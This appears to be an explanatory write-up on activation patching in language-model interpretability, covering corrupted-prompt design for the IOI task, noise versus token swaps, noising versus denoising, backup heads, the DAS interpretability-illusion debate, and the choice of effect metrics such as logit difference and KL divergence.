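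Take the IOI prompt "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". An experimenter can change which names appear, which of them is the indirect object, where the indirect object stands in the first clause, or whether a name repeats at all. Most of the prompts below come from a list by Heimersheim and Nanda. The one that changes only the position comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

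| Prompt | Right answer | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … John (clean) | Mary, named second | |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Bob, named second | The names, but not their roles or positions |
| John and Mary … Mary | John, named first | Which name is the indirect object, and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | John, named second | Which name is the indirect object, but not its position |
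| Mary and John … John | Mary, named first | The indirect object's position, but not its name |
| John and Mary … Alice | None | Whether a name repeats |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | The names and whether one repeats |

Anyone who consults the original list should know that its description of "Mary and John … Mary" fits "Mary and John … John" better.

Comparing rows shows which property a head carries. If a head scores high with "John and Mary … Mary" and near zero with "Mary and John … Mary", it probably carries the indirect object's position, because both corrupted prompts change the answer to John but only the first changes that position. The S-inhibition heads should behave roughly like this, since most of their signal concerns the position of the repeated name.

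The position-only prompt needs its own score because Mary is the right answer to both prompts. The two logit differences are therefore nearly equal, and the usual normalisation divides by almost zero. A patch that carries over only the position signal still makes the name movers attend to the wrong name, so Makelov and colleagues measured the drop in logit difference as a fraction of its clean value.

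The corrupted prompt also sets the zero point of the normalised effect. With "John and Mary … Mary", the logit difference between Mary and John might be 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted one. A patch that only destroyed the evidence for John would raise the difference from −4 to 0, giving a normalised effect of 0.5, even though it supplied no information about Mary. With three new names, the corrupted run starts near 0, so the same damage would give a normalised effect near 0.

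Heimersheim and Nanda recommend exploring with prompts that differ only slightly, because small differences narrow down what each component tracks. To confirm a circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) used the same approach in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* to study letter counting in models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Starting from "The number of a's in apple is", they changed the word to "ada", the letter to "p", or both. They kept a pair only if the model favoured the right count on the clean prompt, and by at least 0.5 more than on the corrupted one. They needed a filter like this because the Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered "1" whatever the word was, and patching has nothing to trace if a model's output is the same on both prompts.

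The choice of which token to change also affects which heads patching detects. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary" and patched one head at a time, they detected only one of the three name movers. When they instead changed the two names in the first clause, nearly every variant of the method detected all three. They suggest that patching with the first corruption traces which name is the indirect object and where it stands, while patching with the second traces where the model processes the names. They recommend trying several corruptions.

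### Noise or a swapped token

Writing matched prompts takes work, and some facts have no obvious counterpart with the same number of tokens. An older method uses only one prompt and adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of its important tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping in a similar token with adding noise scaled to three times the standard deviation of the embeddings.

Their first test used 145 pairs of factual prompts, with subjects like the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. They corrupted the subject in GPT-2 XL, then restored the MLPs at the subject's last token, five adjacent layers at a time. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 when they corrupted the subject with noise, but the peak was barely visible when they swapped tokens instead. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped tokens.

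A higher peak alone doesn't show whether noise is better or worse than the other methods, because nobody knows the true location of a fact in these models. Noise doesn't always give the sharpest result either. Swapped tokens gave a sharper one on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, and Li and Janson's trained constant localized recall more sharply than noise in GPT-2 XL.

IOI is a better test because earlier work had already mapped the circuit. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in 500 prompts and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With the probability of the right name as the measure, they detected these heads:

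| Class of head | Swapped token | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate token heads | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-inhibition heads | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name movers | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction heads | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Each method found six of the 13 heads, but not the same six. Noise also made head 0.10, a duplicate token head that normally helps, appear to hurt performance. This head is in the first layer and reads the noisy embeddings directly, and its usual attention from the second "John" to the first largely disappeared.

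On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. Swapping the token preserved this pattern with the names reversed. Under noise, their attention split between the two names, with 0.26 on the indirect object and 0.21 on the subject. Zhang and Nanda take this as tentative evidence that noise pushes the model off distribution.

The split by itself is weak evidence, since a head that had only lost track of which name was repeated would also divide its attention. In a more convincing experiment, Zhang and Nanda restored the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads, which largely determine where the name movers attend. After a token swap, this brought the normalised logit difference to 1.04, a full recovery, but after noise it reached only 0.49. If noise had removed only the information those heads carry, restoring their outputs should have worked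 about as well in both cases.

The results also depend on how strong the noise is. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a model can still recover the right answer if the noise is slightly weaker than in the original factual-recall study. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens whenever suitable replacements exist and using noise as a fallback.

### Restoring several layers at once

The factual-recall experiments restored a window of adjacent MLP layers because restoring a single layer often has a small effect. Zhang and Nanda compared the peak effect of restoring a window jointly with the peak obtained by restoring each layer separately and summing the effects over the same window. When they corrupted prompts with noise and measured probability, as the original study did, the joint peak was 1.40 times as high as the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times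 for ten. Across other settings, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher.

They suggest that restoring a window may block corrupted information from passing between its layers, or that the layers may do something together that none does alone. A third possible explanation is that probability doesn't rise linearly with log-odds. Suppose two independent layers each add 2 to the log-odds of "Paris", which start at −4. Restoring either one raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.12, so the two gains sum to about 0.20. Restoring both raises it to 0.50, a gain of 0.48, even though the layers don't interact. This can't be the whole explanation, because the comparison also covered the logit difference, where independent effects simply add.

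A peak from a five-layer window therefore reflects all five layers together and may not mean that the middle layer matters. Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first.

### Noising and denoising

After choosing the prompts, the experimenter can patch in either direction. Denoising patches clean activations into the corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising patches corrupted activations into the clean run to test whether the activations they replace are necessary to maintain it.

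Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two logic gates. Components A and B feed into C, and only C affects the output. On the clean prompt A and B are both on, and on the corrupted prompt both are off. C needs both inputs to be on if it is an AND gate, but only one if it is an OR gate.

| Patch | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Denoise A alone | No effect | Restores the behaviour |
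| Denoise B alone | No effect | Restores the behaviour |
| Denoise C | Restores the behaviour | Restores the behaviour |
| Noise A alone | Breaks the behaviour | No effect |
| Noise B alone | Breaks the behaviour | No effect |
| Noise C | Breaks the behaviour | Breaks the behaviour |

Noising finds every component of the AND gate, while denoising finds only C. The reverse is true for the OR gate. In Heimersheim and Nanda's guide, the entry for noising an OR gate mistakenly says "denoising" twice, so the table here differs from their text.

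Patching in only one direction misses one kind of structure. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that existing search methods recovered complete AND and ADDER gates (an ADDER's inputs add up), but not complete OR gates. Testing combinations of components would find the complete OR gates, but the number of combinations grows too fast. The proposed solution is to run both noising and denoising, which adds little computation and also distinguishes the gate types. An input that only noising detects belongs to an AND gate, and one that only denoising detects belongs to an OR gate. An input to an ADDER gate shows a partial effect in both directions.

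A component can be sufficient to restore the answer and still depend on earlier components. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising finds both word embeddings, the head, and the neuron. Denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron, since neither word is enough alone. Denoising the neuron works because its clean activation is the result of everything before it. For the same reason, denoising the whole residual stream at the last token of the last layer always restores the answer, but doesn't show where the model computed it.

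Patching individual connections shows the same asymmetry. Denoising only a cross-section of the circuit, the path from "Nobel" to the head and the path from "Peace" to the neuron, is enough to restore "Prize". To keep "Prize" while noising everything else, the experimenter must leave the whole circuit clean, which also includes the path from the head to the neuron.

With mirrored prompts, however, denoising and noising are the same experiment. Patching activations from "John and Mary … John" into a run on "John and Mary … Mary" is denoising if the first prompt counts as clean, and noising if the second does. If the dataset contains every pair in both orders, the normalised averages for the two directions are identical. Testing sufficiency and necessity separately requires a corrupted prompt that does not elicit the behaviour, such as "Alice and Bob … Charlie".

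### Backup heads

Noising can miss a component that the model depends on if another component takes over when the first one fails. The backup name movers in IOI do this, and the same happens in larger models. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They measured how much each layer's output directly added to the logit of the model's top answer, then replaced that output with the layer's outputs on 15 other prompts and measured how far the logit fell.

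The fall from replacing a layer's output should be at least as large as the layer's direct contribution, since the replacement may also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, it was smaller. In the worked examples, ablating an important attention layer increased the contribution of a later one, attention layer 20. DeepMind trained the model without dropout, so training with missing components doesn't explain the effect.

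Heimersheim and Nanda, citing McGrath and colleagues, put the compensation at about 0.7 of what the lost component contributed. At that rate, ablating a head that adds 2 to a logit would lower the logit by only 0.6, which is usually still visible. But the fraction varies. In IOI, disabling all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%.

Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of a component and its backup as an OR gate. This explains why noising the main component has little effect, but it doesn't fit a backup that is inactive in the clean run. Suppose head B copies the answer only when head A doesn't. Noising A changes nothing because B then copies the answer, and noising B has no effect because B was already inactive. Denoising A restores the behaviour, but denoising B doesn't, because B is inactive in the clean run that the patch comes from. No single patch in either direction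 detects B, although noising A and B together breaks the behaviour.

The remedy is to remove the main components first and then test the rest. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) does this for the eight known backup heads in IOI, scoring each head by how much its effect grows once the three name movers are removed. The chance that a random backup head scored above a random other head was 0.60 with the model intact, not much better than guessing, and 0.94 with the name movers removed. The method only works if the experimenter already knows which heads to remove.

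Not all compensation comes from idle heads. Three other processes can produce it or something like it:

- The model rescales the final residual stream to a standard size before computing logits. Removing a component usually shrinks the stream, so the rescaling enlarges what the other components wrote. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), attribute part of the compensation to this. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined in their true-or-false task.
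- Some heads suppress whichever token the model is about to predict. When an ablation weakens the prediction, the suppression weakens too.
- More generally, a component may already oppose the ablated one in the intact model, as in the account of ablation doses by Ahmad and colleagues. A backup that switches on at some level of damage would give a bent line. They fitted straight lines at three doses, and the lines predicted two intermediate doses to within 9% of each component's range, at the median.

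*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) finds signs of both recruitment and release in Pythia-410M, a small open model. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads one by one, the response of the backup heads grew and the suppression fell almost to zero. When they removed the retrieval heads' output only from what selected later heads read directly, the backup heads' response did not increase, so at least part of what triggers them must arrive by another route.

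An experimenter can tell some of these cases apart with single patches. Ablating a component that was already opposing the answer improves performance, which identifies it as a negative component, while ablating an idle backup has no effect.

### When patching and ablation disagree

Patching and ablation can give different answers even when nothing compensates. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proved this for an idealised model in which each component adds its own term to a score and the sign of the score decides the answer. Let component $i$ contribute $c_i(x)$ on prompt $x$. Patching it from prompt $x'$ into a run on $x$ changes the score by

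$$c_i(x') - c_i(x)$$

and deleting it changes the score by

$$-c_i(x)$$

The first depends on the difference between the prompts, the second depends on the component's level on one of them, and neither limits the other.

In Khemais's example, the score on $x$ is −1, and each of several components contributes −0.5 on $x$ and 1 on $x'$. Patching any one of them from $x'$ into $x$ adds 1.5, which raises the score to 0.5 and is sufficient to flip the decision. Deleting any one adds only 0.5, which leaves the score at −0.5 and the decision unchanged.

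The opposite can happen too. If a component contributes −2 on both prompts, patching it changes nothing, but deleting it raises the score from −1 to 1.

Khemais attributes the mismatch to redundancy, but the example also works with only one component. If the rest of the model contributes −0.5 on both prompts, the scores are −1 and 0.5, and again the patch flips the decision and the deletion doesn't. The mismatch depends on where zero falls relative to the component's two values, as on the dose scale for ablations. Substituting the average of the two values would move the score half as far as the patch does.

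Real networks don't fit the idealised model exactly, because ablating a head also changes what the MLP in its own layer computes. Khemais still found the pattern in a small transformer trained on an artificial task. Patching one site pushed the output past that of the prompt the activation came from, but ablating that site left most of the answers correct. The idealised model predicted the effects of ablation less well when these interactions were larger (rank correlation −0.83 over 39 ablations).

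### Patching a single direction

A patch may also be sufficient for a reason that has nothing to do with how the model normally works. This is a particular danger when the experimenter patches one direction within an activation instead of the whole of it. Patching along a direction $v$ of length one replaces the activation $h$ with

$$h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v$$

where $h'$ is the activation from the other prompt. Researchers often find $v$ by distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains it so that the patch has the desired effect on the output.

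Makelov and colleagues use a small network to show what can go wrong. It has three hidden units and copies its input $x$ to its output. The units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is always zero, though changing it would change the output.

Suppose the experimenter runs the network on 1 and patches from a run on 5, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden activation goes from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, matching the run on 5. The patch looks completely successful, but it did not change the third unit, which normally carries the signal. Instead, it used variation in the first unit, which is disconnected from the output, to activate the second, which is normally dormant.

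This can easily happen in transformers. GPT-2 small's MLPs have 3,072 neurons and write to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of the neurons' activation space have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a subspace that encodes the indirect object's position in IOI, at the last token in layer 8. They measured how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name now has the higher logit on average.

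| What they patched | Whole activation | Trained direction | Direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

For the residual stream, the "disconnected" part of a direction is the part that doesn't affect where the three name movers attend. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect when this part is removed, while the MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly helps the model give the right answer. Makelov and colleagues could also find a direction with a stronger effect than the original MLP direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that DAS had found something the MLP had learned.

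Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, make three main objections to this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*.

First, a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also fails the test of removing the disconnected part. In the three-unit network, the third unit's direction has a disconnected part. When Wu and colleagues removed it and patched from 5 into 1, the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

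That result depends on scaling. Wu and colleagues patched with the remaining part of the direction without rescaling it, and its length is less than one. Rescaling it to length one gives an output of 5, which removes the discrepancy, although they write that rescaling would make it larger. However, the rescaled remainder of the illusory direction also gives 5. The network's output is a single number, so only one direction in the hidden layer affects it, and both remainders lie along that direction. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works, and Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the network's hidden layer swaps the roles of the two directions.

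Their second objection concerns IOI itself, where patching the MLP direction changed the model's prediction to the other name only 4.2% of the time. Wu and colleagues took this to mean that the search had found nothing, since the logit difference can fall by a large percentage when it is tiny to begin with. But the clean logit difference averages about 3.5, so a 46.7% fall is about 1.6, enough to cut the odds in favour of the right name by a factor of five. A few components with this effect would together change the answer. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream, and they also concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about position. The dispute is whether DAS gave a false positive or a correct negative in the MLP.

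The third objection is to Makelov and colleagues' factual recall experiment, which trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may fit only that pair, and a patch trained to produce one particular answer shows little about how the model recalls facts. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the IOI result, which they tested on new names and sentence templates.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about the network's geometry. Geiger later also co-authored the version of the illusion paper published at a machine learning conference (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

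*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines how patching part of an activation can have a larger effect than patching the whole. It proves that when an activation is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching the parts add up, to first order, to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the layer 8 MLP, the rest would have to contribute about −55 percentage points. Even in the successful case, the direction in the residual stream, patching the direction has an effect 17 points larger than patching the whole stream.

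Training favours directions with this excess if its objective keeps rewarding a larger effect, as the usual DAS objectives do. Patching the whole state just before the output has exactly the same effect as changing the entire prompt. On a sentiment task, directions trained in the usual way had two to almost five times that effect in six small models. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, to target the effect of changing the prompt, the results across 14 models came close to that target. A larger effect is therefore not evidence that a direction isolates a concept more cleanly.

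They recommend using the effect of patching the whole activation as the reference for any learned direction. This comparison exposes the MLP result, where patching the learned direction gives 46.7% and patching the whole activation gives −8%. It would not expose the three-unit network, where both the whole activation and the illusory direction give 5. When the whole activation is patched, the illusory direction and the third unit each add 4 to the output and the remaining direction subtracts 4, so the net change is the same as from the illusory direction alone.

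## Which number to measure the effect by

Each patched run ends with a logit for every token in the vocabulary, more than 50,000 in GPT-2 small. Experimenters have to reduce these to one number before comparing components, and which number they choose can change which components seem to matter.

Let $z_i$ be the logit of token $i$ and $P(i)$ its probability. Let $r$ be the right answer to the clean prompt and $r'$ a wrong answer, usually the right answer to the corrupted prompt. The common measures are:

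- The logit difference is $z_r - z_{r'}$.
- The log probability of the right answer is $\log P(r) = z_r - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$.
- The probability of the right answer is $P(r)$.
- The KL divergence from the clean run is $D = \sum_i P_{\text{clean}}(i) \log \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(i)}{P(i)}$. It is 0 when the output matches the clean run exactly.
- Accuracy is 1 if the right answer has the highest logit and 0 otherwise. Rank is the number of tokens with a higher logit than the right answer.

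Experimenters can normalise the other measures to a 0-to-1 scale as they do the logit difference, by dividing the patched run's change from the corrupted run by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. For KL divergence the clean value is 0, so the effect simplifies to $1 - D_{\text{patched}}/D_{\text{corrupted}}$. The fraction is unreliable when the clean and corrupted scores are close, as with the position-only IOI prompt. With many prompts, averaging before dividing rather than after can also change the result.

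### One patch, three baselines

Suppose "Paris" and "Rome" are the only two tokens. The probability of "Paris" is then $1/(1+e^{-\text{LD}})$, where LD is the logit difference. A patch adds 2 to the logit difference, which is 4 in the clean run.

| Logit difference | Change in log probability | Change in probability | Fall in KL divergence | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 to −4 | +1.98 | +1.55 points | 1.95 | Stays "Rome" |
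| −1 to +1 | +1.00 | +46.2 points | 0.96 | Becomes "Paris" |
| +4 to +6 | +0.02 | +1.55 points | −0.02 | Stays "Paris" |

Suppose a patch raises the logit difference in favor of "Paris" by 2. The probability of "Paris" rises 30 times as much from a baseline logit difference of −1 as from −6 or +4. Log probability rises by nearly 2 from the baseline of −6 but hardly changes once "Paris" is already the likely answer. KL divergence behaves much like log probability until the patch overshoots the clean run, when it shows a small move away from that run. Accuracy changes only when the model's answer flips.

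Heimersheim and Nanda show the same distortions in GPT-2 medium, on a prompt asking which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Around layer 17, the logit difference rose modestly but the probability jumped. Log probability levelled off after that layer. The rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15, where its logit passed those of the last competing tokens, and hardly changed elsewhere.

### The case for the logit difference

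The final residual stream is the sum of everything the components wrote to it. If component $i$ wrote $c_i$, the model rescales the stream by a factor $s$, and $u_r$ is the vector that reads off the logit of token $r$, then, leaving out constant terms,

$$z_r - z_{r'} = \frac{1}{s}\sum_i (u_r - u_{r'})\cdot c_i$$

Each component adds its own amount to the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. On an IOI prompt, it adds 1 to the logit difference whatever the other components do, but its effect on the probability depends on the baseline set by those other components.

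The sum covers only what a component writes directly to the output, while a patch also changes what later components compute. The patch can change the factor $s$ too, because $s$ depends on the whole stream. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore call the logit difference a mostly linear function of the residual stream, and they note that the argument fails for components that respond to the logit difference itself.

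Taking a difference also cancels anything that raises both answers equally. Zhang and Nanda imagine a head that boosts every name. It would help GPT-2 small complete IOI sentences but not choose between Mary and John, so they argue that it shouldn't count as part of the IOI circuit. Measuring the effect by the log probability or the logit of "Mary" alone would make the head look important. Adding 1 to every logit would also raise the logit of "Mary" without changing the output. Subtracting the mean from every logit helps with this second problem.

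The right answer's logit alone often gives results similar to those from the logit difference. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) compared the right answer's logit, the wrong answer's logit and their difference, and found no significant difference in the information flow they revealed. It then used only the right answer's logit.

The cancellation is a drawback if the experimenter wants to detect the boost to names, as in the worked example on ablation.

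Probability can also miss components that hurt performance. It can't fall below zero, so if the corrupted prompt has already made the right answer very unlikely, a harmful component has almost no room to lower it further. This happened with head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers in IOI. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03. Across all heads, the average effect was 0.003 with a standard deviation of 0.015, so a harmful head had to lower the probability by at least 0.027 to count as detected. Head 11.10 wasn't detected because it lowered the probability by only 0.022, even though that was almost three quarters of what remained.

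Logit difference and KL divergence each detected both negative name movers. Switching from probability to logit difference raised the total number of circuit heads detected from six to seven of 13. Corrupting the prompt with noise instead left the original answer with a probability of 0.13, and both negative heads were visible even with probability as the metric.

They tested this explanation by replacing all the names with three unrelated ones, which cut the probability of the original answer to 0.0005. The logit difference still detected both negative name movers after this change, but probability detected neither.

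This is good evidence against using probability, but it doesn't favour the logit difference over log probability, which has no lower limit either. It also comes only from denoising, in models of up to 6 billion parameters. In noising, the upper limit of probability is the problem. Corrupting a harmful head should raise the probability of the right answer, but that probability can't rise much if it is already close to 1.

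### Where factual recall appears to happen

The choice of measure can also change the apparent location of a computation. An earlier study had concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls a fact mainly in the MLPs at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP outputs at every token position, in windows of five layers, and added up the effects over all layers. They then divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens:

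| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped token | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Measured by probability, the last subject token clearly has the largest effect. Measured by logit difference, its lead is small with swapped tokens, and with noise the middle tokens have a larger total effect. The choice of measure also affected the pattern in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

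Part of the reason may be that probability exaggerates large effects when it starts low. In the two-token example, if the logit difference starts at −4, patches that raise it by 1 and 2 raise the probability by 2.9 and 10.1 percentage points, so an effect twice as large counts 3.4 times as much. Many small effects at the middle tokens would then count for less than a few large ones at the last token. However, the logit difference could overstate the middle tokens if patching there weakens "Rome" without strengthening "Paris". These ratios can't establish where the model recalls the fact, but they show that the conclusion depends partly on the measure.

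### Damage that looks like recovery

The wrong answer usually has a high logit in the corrupted run, so a patch that only damages the model tends to lower that logit and raise the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda list this as the main source of false positives when measuring by logit difference.

As we saw when choosing a corrupted prompt, with mirrored prompts a patch can get a normalised effect of 0.5 on the logit difference just by destroying the evidence for the wrong name. Even a patch that set every logit to zero would score 0.5, although it would leave the model guessing uniformly over its whole vocabulary. The log probability of "Mary" would reveal the problem by falling. If the two names were the only likely answers in the corrupted run, with a logit difference of −4, it would drop from about −4 to −10.8.

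Checking each answer separately is therefore useful. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does this for the open model Qwen3-4B by reporting the log probabilities of the clean and corrupted answers along with the logit difference. A patch that carries over the right information should both raise the probability of the clean answer and lower that of the corrupted one.

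Even that check can mislead, because probabilities sum to 1. If a patch removes most of the evidence for "Rome", every other token becomes more likely, including "Paris". Comparing "Paris" with a city that neither prompt supports, such as "Berlin", would show whether the patch favours "Paris" in particular.

Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, instead set a minimum on the total probability of the two possible answers. They gave three open models rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", and counted how often a patch flipped the answer. A flip counted only if "dog" and "cat" together kept at least 0.30 of the probability. With this minimum, a random vector of the same length as the real activation flipped the answer only about 2% of the time in Gemma-3-4B, whereas patches that carried the truth value of the rule's condition flipped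 it nearly always. The threshold is lenient, since a patch can move 70% of the probability to unrelated words and still pass.

### Choosing the wrong answer

"Mary" and "John" are an obvious pair, but many tasks have several plausible wrong answers. Suppose a question has four options, with logits of 10 for the right answer and 12, 11.5 and 8 for the wrong options A, B and C. A patch lowers A's logit from 12 to 9 and leaves the others unchanged.

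| The right answer's logit minus | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | −2 | +1 | +3 |
| The highest wrong option | −2 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| The mean of the two highest wrong options | −1.75 | −0.25 | +1.5 |
| The mean of all four options | −0.375 | +0.375 | +0.75 |

The ranking of components can also change. A patch that lowered B by 3 instead would score 0 against option A but 1.5 against the mean of the two highest.

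Published studies use all of these alternatives to a fixed wrong answer. In their letter-counting study, Datta and colleagues subtract the mean of the two most likely wrong tokens, which in practice are the two wrong counts among 1, 2 and 3. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, subtract the highest wrong logit. Using the highest wrong logit matches the decision the model makes, but the comparison token can change partway through, as it does from A to B in the example. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures how the right answer's logit changes relative to the mean of four options and, separately, whether that logit becomes the highest. The relative measure also detects patches that work by lowering the wrong options.

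When the prompts contrast two particular answers, comparing those answers measures the same contrast. An average over wrong answers makes more sense when the corrupted prompt doesn't point to any one of them.

### When KL divergence is better

KL divergence can be calculated without specifying a wrong answer, so it is useful when the behaviour isn't a choice between a few tokens. It also suits models that rarely produce the right answer. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) chose it for a model with an unusual residual stream because only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts passed a check that the model could recall the fact. The other prompts had no correct behaviour to restore, but KL divergence could still measure how much each patch changed the output.

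Another use is judging a whole circuit. A circuit can score well on logit difference by including half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones. KL divergence counts a deviation in either direction as an error, but Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it also picks up variation unrelated to the task.

One way to reduce this problem is to measure the patched output against both unpatched runs. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of how adding a vector to a model's activations changes whether it refuses requests, does this with what it calls directional KL divergence:

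$$m = D(P_{\text{corrupted}}\,\|\,P_{\text{patched}}) - D(P_{\text{clean}}\,\|\,P_{\text{patched}})$$

The results closely matched those from the logit difference. A short calculation explains why. Writing out the logarithms and cancelling the softmax denominator gives

$$m = \sum_i \big(P_{\text{clean}}(i) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(i)\big)\, z_i + \text{constant}$$

where $z_i$ are the patched logits. Directional KL divergence is therefore a weighted logit difference. Tokens that the clean prompt makes more likely have positive weights, and tokens that the corrupted prompt makes more likely have negative ones. If the clean run gives all its probability to "Mary" and the corrupted run gives all of its own to "John", this is the ordinary logit difference plus a constant. It keeps the linearity and the cancellation without requiring anyone to choose a wrong token.

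Ordinary KL divergence makes small effects look even smaller, because near the clean output it grows with the square of the change in logits. If two answers start out equally likely, moving the logit difference by 1 gives a divergence of 0.12, while moving it by 0.1 gives 0.00125, about one hundredth as much.

Scores this small are also hard to compute accurately, because the standard formula adds and subtracts much larger terms and the rounding errors can be larger than the result. In *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked the scores that a circuit-finding library gave to edges in GPT-2 models at ordinary 32-bit precision. They counted a score as wrong if it was negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be, or more than 10% off.

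| Task and model | Wrong scores | Negative scores |
|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 19.3% | 1,449 |
| Year completion, GPT-2 small | 45.8% | 3,271 |
| IOI, GPT-2 medium | 58.8% | 4,401 |

The errors were in scores below about one millionth, and the 1,000 highest-scoring edges were the same as with exact calculation. An experimenter looking for the main edges can ignore the problem at this precision, but one who sets a very low threshold for keeping edges can't. At 16-bit precision the top edges changed too, and in GPT-2 medium only 38% of the 1,000 highest were correct. Setting negative scores to zero hides the obvious errors but leaves those in positive scores. Yang and colleagues instead calculate the divergence directly from the logits, as a sum of terms that cannot be negative, which removed all the errors at 32-bit precision.

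KL divergence can also become infinite if rounding turns a token's probability into exactly zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports this for Pythia-160M, a small open model, and uses differences in logits or probabilities for its main results. Where KL divergence was usable, it led to much the same conclusions.

### When accuracy or probability is better

Accuracy is a poor metric for finding components because most answers depend on several of them. Suppose the logit difference is −3 and restoring any one of three heads adds 2. Restoring one head leaves the answer wrong, so each head scores zero, though restoring all three brings the difference to +3. If the baseline were −1, each head alone would fix the answer and get full credit. The same problem explains part of the dispute over the layer 8 MLP in IOI, where patching a trained direction changed few answers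 but cut the logit difference almost in half.

Accuracy is more useful for confirming a finished circuit, because it measures what the experimenter usually wanted to explain, which is whether the model gets the answer right. Heimersheim and Nanda expect all the measures to agree by that stage.

Probability is useful for describing what the model does. Datta and colleagues use the logit difference for patching, but to find where the model suppresses the right count, they subtract the right answer's probability from the probability of the model's answer and track this gap through the layers. A gap in probability is easier to interpret there, and they don't use it to measure how much each component contributes.

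The measure can also be something inside the model, such as how strongly a name mover head attends to "Mary". This helps find what controls that head even if other heads mask its effect on the answer. These measures are all easy to compute once the patched run is done, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend recording several and trusting the logit difference most when the measures conflict.

### Longer outputs

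Almost all work on circuits uses tasks with one-token answers, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out. The simplest way to study a longer output is to find one token where the behaviour starts. At the end of a sentence, *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) measures the logit of an opening square bracket minus the logit of a full stop. This shows whether the model is about to cite something, but not whether it will cite the right source.

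Scoring the whole answer is better when the first token doesn't settle it. If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, 130 and 170 begin with the same token, and the logit difference at that token is always zero. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how models read values from bar charts, feeds the model each candidate answer one token at a time and adds up the log probabilities:

$$S(a) = \sum_{t} \log P(a_t \mid \text{prompt}, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1})$$

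Feeding in the answer this way is called teacher forcing. The measure is $S$ for the original answer minus $S$ for the counterfactual one, normalised as usual. After the first token where the answers differ, the log probabilities come from different contexts, so their softmax denominators no longer cancel. The argument that effects add up is therefore weaker here than for single logits.

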